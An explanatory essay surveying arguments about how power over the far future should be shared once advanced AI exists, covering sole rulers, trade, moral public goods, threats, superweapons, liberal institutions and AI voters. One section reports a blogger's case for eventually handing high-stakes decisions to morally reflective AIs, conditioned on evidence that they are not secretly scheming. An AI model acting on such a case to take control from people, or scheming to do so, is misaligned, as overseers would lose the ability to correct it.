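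A sole ruler has nobody to trade with. His subjects might give everything they have to free the digital servants in his palace, but they own nothing that he couldn't take. He could divide the galaxies among several of his own values, but if he doesn't care about the servants at all, nobody has anything to offer him in exchange for freeing them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that even a small ruling group may not include anyone with the right moral view.

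Trade works less well when people want the same resources. Two believers who each want as many worshippers as possible for a different god have little to exchange, since nobody can worship both gods at once. Either might make a better deal with an environmentalist. The ninety holders in the example might also start to want distant galaxies once they had all they wanted nearby, so the result could depend on when they bargained. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people whose wishes never level off as in the general population. If so, and if one person in a thousand is an altruist, about one in a hundred of those competing for the distant galaxies would be an altruist.

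Goldstein and Salib object that this treats the amount of resources as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in building efficient computers. Together they would reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range as the universe expands, and get more out of each galaxy. This would help even if each civilisation wanted all the resources for itself. But more resources won't make the future much better if both spend them on worthless things.

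### Paying for what everyone wants a little

People can also cooperate on something they all value slightly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, uses the term *moral public goods* for things that many people want for moral reasons, like an end to factory farming, but that nobody wants enough to pay for alone.

Their example has $100 trillion to spend. Everyone wants ordinary comforts, but values each additional one less. They also want simulations of themselves, and care one five-billionth as much about creating happy civilisations as about those simulations. A sole ruler with these preferences would spend $400 on comforts and the rest on simulations of himself. Ten billion people who shared the money but couldn't coordinate would spend $4 trillion on comforts and $96 trillion on simulations.

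If the ten billion people can make a binding agreement, then for every dollar one person puts towards happy civilisations, each of the others adds a dollar too. Although they are no more altruistic than the sole ruler, each gets $10 billion of the shared good for $1, so together they spend $99 trillion on it and only $1 trillion on comforts.

But each person would do better still by letting the others pay. Governments solve this problem today by taxing people, and a voluntary scheme that would work as well proved surprisingly hard to design. The result also depends on what people want. If they always spend a fixed share of their money on others, as the figures for billionaires might suggest, making the shared good cheaper won't persuade them to spend more on it. What they all want might also be worthless or cruel.

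A sole ruler might also have partners he can never meet or influence. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many other rulers who reason as he does, so his own choice would be evidence about theirs. If he builds happy civilisations instead of simulations of himself, he should expect many of the others to do so too, and he would value the happy civilisations they create. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think this could give even a world dictator a strong reason to be generous. But he would have to care at least slightly about those distant civilisations, and accept that evidence about people he can't influence is a reason to act.

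### Threats

Once several people have power, they can threaten one another as well as trade. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to torment millions of animals unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat, and if he gives in, he has less to spend on what he thinks is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with the right moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves, so extortion could take most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

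Carrying out even a few threats could cancel all the gains from trade. Suppose people use 98 percent of resources well and 2 percent to carry out threats of torment, and a unit spent on torment does fifty times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The future's value is then 0.98 − 0.02 × 50, or −0.02, which is slightly worse than nothing.

Sole rule has an advantage in avoiding threats, since nobody can threaten the ruler and he has no need to threaten anyone. It is unclear whether a legal system could protect many holders of power equally well. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they haven't studied threats closely and that researchers are reluctant to publish on the subject because learning about threats may encourage people to make them.

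### When anyone could build a superweapon

With a hundred independent holders of power, at least one almost certainly aims at the good, but it may also be likely that at least one is truly horrible. If each has a 1 percent chance of being truly horrible, the low end of Herd's range for a sole ruler, the chance that at least one is comes to 63 percent. At 10 percent, the high end, it is practically certain. A good person with a hundredth of the world's resources can do about a hundredth of the possible good, but a horrible person with the same share might be able to destroy everything.

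In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd argues that this makes it unstable for many people to hold AI that can design new weapons and build still more powerful AI. For everyone to be safe, defence would have to beat attack for every weapon anybody could invent, including engineered viruses, tiny assassin drones and diverted asteroids. Whoever struck first might win, so the most vicious people would have an advantage. Governments could try to watch every computer and workshop, but whoever ran that surveillance would have the concentrated power that sharing out AI was supposed to prevent.

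Slepnev replies that defences would improve too. If someone makes a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI can find a cure, and police drones can shoot down assassin drones. A powerful state could more easily detect and stop preparations for a larger attack. He admits somebody might invent a machine that lets them hold the world to ransom from a basement, but thinks this is much less certain than the danger from overlords. He wants ordinary people to have AI so they can look after themselves and resist power on a small scale.

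Herd has the stronger point about the worst weapons, because defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once. But he hasn't shown that the only alternative is a sole ruler. He thinks a small group that cooperated well would probably be safer than one person, because averaging its members' wishes would remove most of the risk from a single horrible member. He also suggests that many parties could share the surveillance, using encryption and AI systems that answered questions about security without revealing anything else, though he doesn't claim to have a working design. Wide access could also come with restrictions. One reader of the debate suggested letting everyone use the same powerful AI under democratically chosen rules.

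The danger may also lessen as people spread out. MacAskill and Assadi think that a group in one star system could probably defend it against a much stronger attacker, because targets are hard to hit from light years away and the defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust. A divided civilisation that survived long enough to settle many stars might therefore stay divided. Herd is less confident, because an accident could eventually break any arrangement that depends on the threat of mutual destruction.

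Slepnev, like Herd, would prefer an AI with good values of its own, or no superintelligence at all.

### Keeping markets and elections

Goldstein and Salib want to keep the existing institutions of liberal societies, namely markets and democratic governments that correct market failures. They imagine a civilisation spread across many planets, some nearly independent, with a few common rules to keep the peace. They think writers on the long-run future spend too much time describing good outcomes and too little on the institutions that might help people find them.

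Goldstein and Salib's best argument for democracy is that it corrects errors. Voters don't have to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. Goldstein and Salib expect error correction to matter more in the far future, when there will be more ways to go wrong and a long-lived dictator could make a bad policy last much longer. A sole ruler has to notice his own mistakes, and nobody can replace him if he doesn't.

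Some argue that competition makes it harder to avoid learning what is right. Someone who moves to the desert to protect his opinions may die without passing them on, while someone who goes out to preach may convince others but risks hearing a good argument against his view. If open discussion favours true ideas over merely catchy ones, moral views should improve over time. A sole ruler doesn't face this pressure, because he would still own everything if he refused to talk to anyone.

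Goldstein and Salib doubt that permanent rule by one power is likely to begin in a liberal democracy. The proposals for making an institution last millions of years assume that it already has uncontested economic and military dominance, which no institution has ever had. Elections, separation of powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent such dominance. That is a good reason to protect them, but they may not survive, because someone whose machines could replace both soldiers and workers would no longer need the people who now enforce the rules.

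Democracy would also need new rules for AI voters. If every AI had a vote, anyone who could afford enough computers could create millions of voters who agreed with them, and a democracy with billions of voters might have as little variety of opinion as a dictatorship. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that only do what a particular person wants, capping the total share of votes that AIs can have, or requiring some random variation in the opinions of new AIs.

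Markets give people what they want and can pay for. If other things also matter, such as the pleasure of minds that own nothing, an efficient market could neglect them forever. Goldstein and Salib accept that their case is weaker on such views of welfare, and that liberalism might achieve only 10 percent of what is physically possible. They would still choose liberalism if every other system did worse.

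### Handing decisions to AIs that reflect

A sole ruler could hand his decisions to a superintelligent adviser, and so could everyone else. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. The blogger expects such AIs to be wiser, kinder and quicker than people.

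The blogger Bentham's Bulldog compares three kinds of world. In an *optimal* world, AIs have found the correct moral view and act on it. In a *compromise* world, there is no correct view, and the AIs follow a mixture of the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of all people would end up wanting the greatest total wellbeing, that view would get half the votes in an imaginary parliament. In an *unguided* world, nobody aims at any moral view. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than a tenth of the value of a compromise one, which is less than 1 percent of the value of an optimal one. Bentham's Bulldog expects an unguided world if people stay in control.

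These figures are guesses, and they depend on the AIs really caring about what is good. Bentham's Bulldog therefore argues that before people hand over control, they should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming, have stable aims but still change their minds for good reasons, and have already made less important decisions well. The blogger doesn't think present AIs meet the condition about stable aims. People could also keep the nearby part of space for themselves and let the AIs decide what to do with the rest.

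A handover to AIs could increase or reduce variety. If the AIs had different designs and could disagree, they would resemble the hundred independent holders. If they were all copies of one system, a single mistake in its training could affect every galaxy, as with a sole ruler. Goldstein and Salib raise a different problem. If the AIs reach a conclusion nearly everybody rejects, society can either force people to accept it, which is illiberal, or let the AIs argue their case, which may have little effect.

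### Very good or nearly worthless?

Some people think that variety in value matters little because nearly all futures will be either very good or close to worthless. Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good impartially should follow a rule of thumb called *Maxipok* and maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", one without an existential catastrophe. Such catastrophes include extinction and anything else that drastically and permanently reduces what civilisation could achieve. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, traces the rule to the assumption that futures divide sharply into very good and nearly worthless ones. They call this assumption *Dichotomy*.

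They consider three arguments for it, one of which is that any civilisation above some threshold will gradually improve until it is nearly ideal. Their counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might never learn what is good or might not care about it.

The next argument is that value has a fairly low upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. MacAskill and Assadi reply that badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If so, a cruel ruler could do far more harm than a good ruler could do good, and some bad futures could be enormously worse than others.

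The last argument is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other. The future would then be excellent if people chose that use and nearly worthless if they didn't. In support of this, more than half of respondents in one survey said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, we notice each further increase in light, sound or weight less strongly, and pleasure may work similarly. MacAskill and Assadi also ask whether you would give up ten years as good as the best moments of your life for a one in a thousand chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with ten neutral years otherwise. They think it is at least unclear that you should, which suggests that the best possible experience isn't a thousand times better than the best we know, but they leave the question open.

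Even if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any other, the future could still have an intermediate value, because people may divide the resources. If a tenth of the galaxies go to people who choose the best use, the future has about a tenth of the best possible value, and if half do, it has about half. A sole ruler can produce the same range. He might give a tenth of his galaxies to a good cause and keep the rest for shrines.

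One reader objected that dividing resources among a great many groups could make Dichotomy more plausible, because the differences between them would average out. The example of the hundred holders supports this. With a million independent holders instead, the standard deviation falls to 0.0003, so nearly every future that avoids extinction scores almost exactly 0.1. But people could still improve those futures by persuading more holders to aim at the good. If each holder had an 11 percent chance of doing so instead of 10 percent, nearly all futures that avoid extinction would score about 0.11.

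MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the practical difference with a choice about world government. In their example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 percent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but be more authoritarian, permanently reducing the value of civilisation by 5 percent. If civilisation would otherwise be worth 1, the expected value is 0.95 with the government and 0.99 without it. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the government, because only the risk of catastrophe matters under that principle.

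Herd's case for a sole ruler involves a similar choice with much larger numbers. If sharing power carries a 30 percent risk of extinction and a sole ruler would remove that risk, the ruler is the better choice only if he would waste less than 30 percent of the value that a surviving, divided world would achieve.
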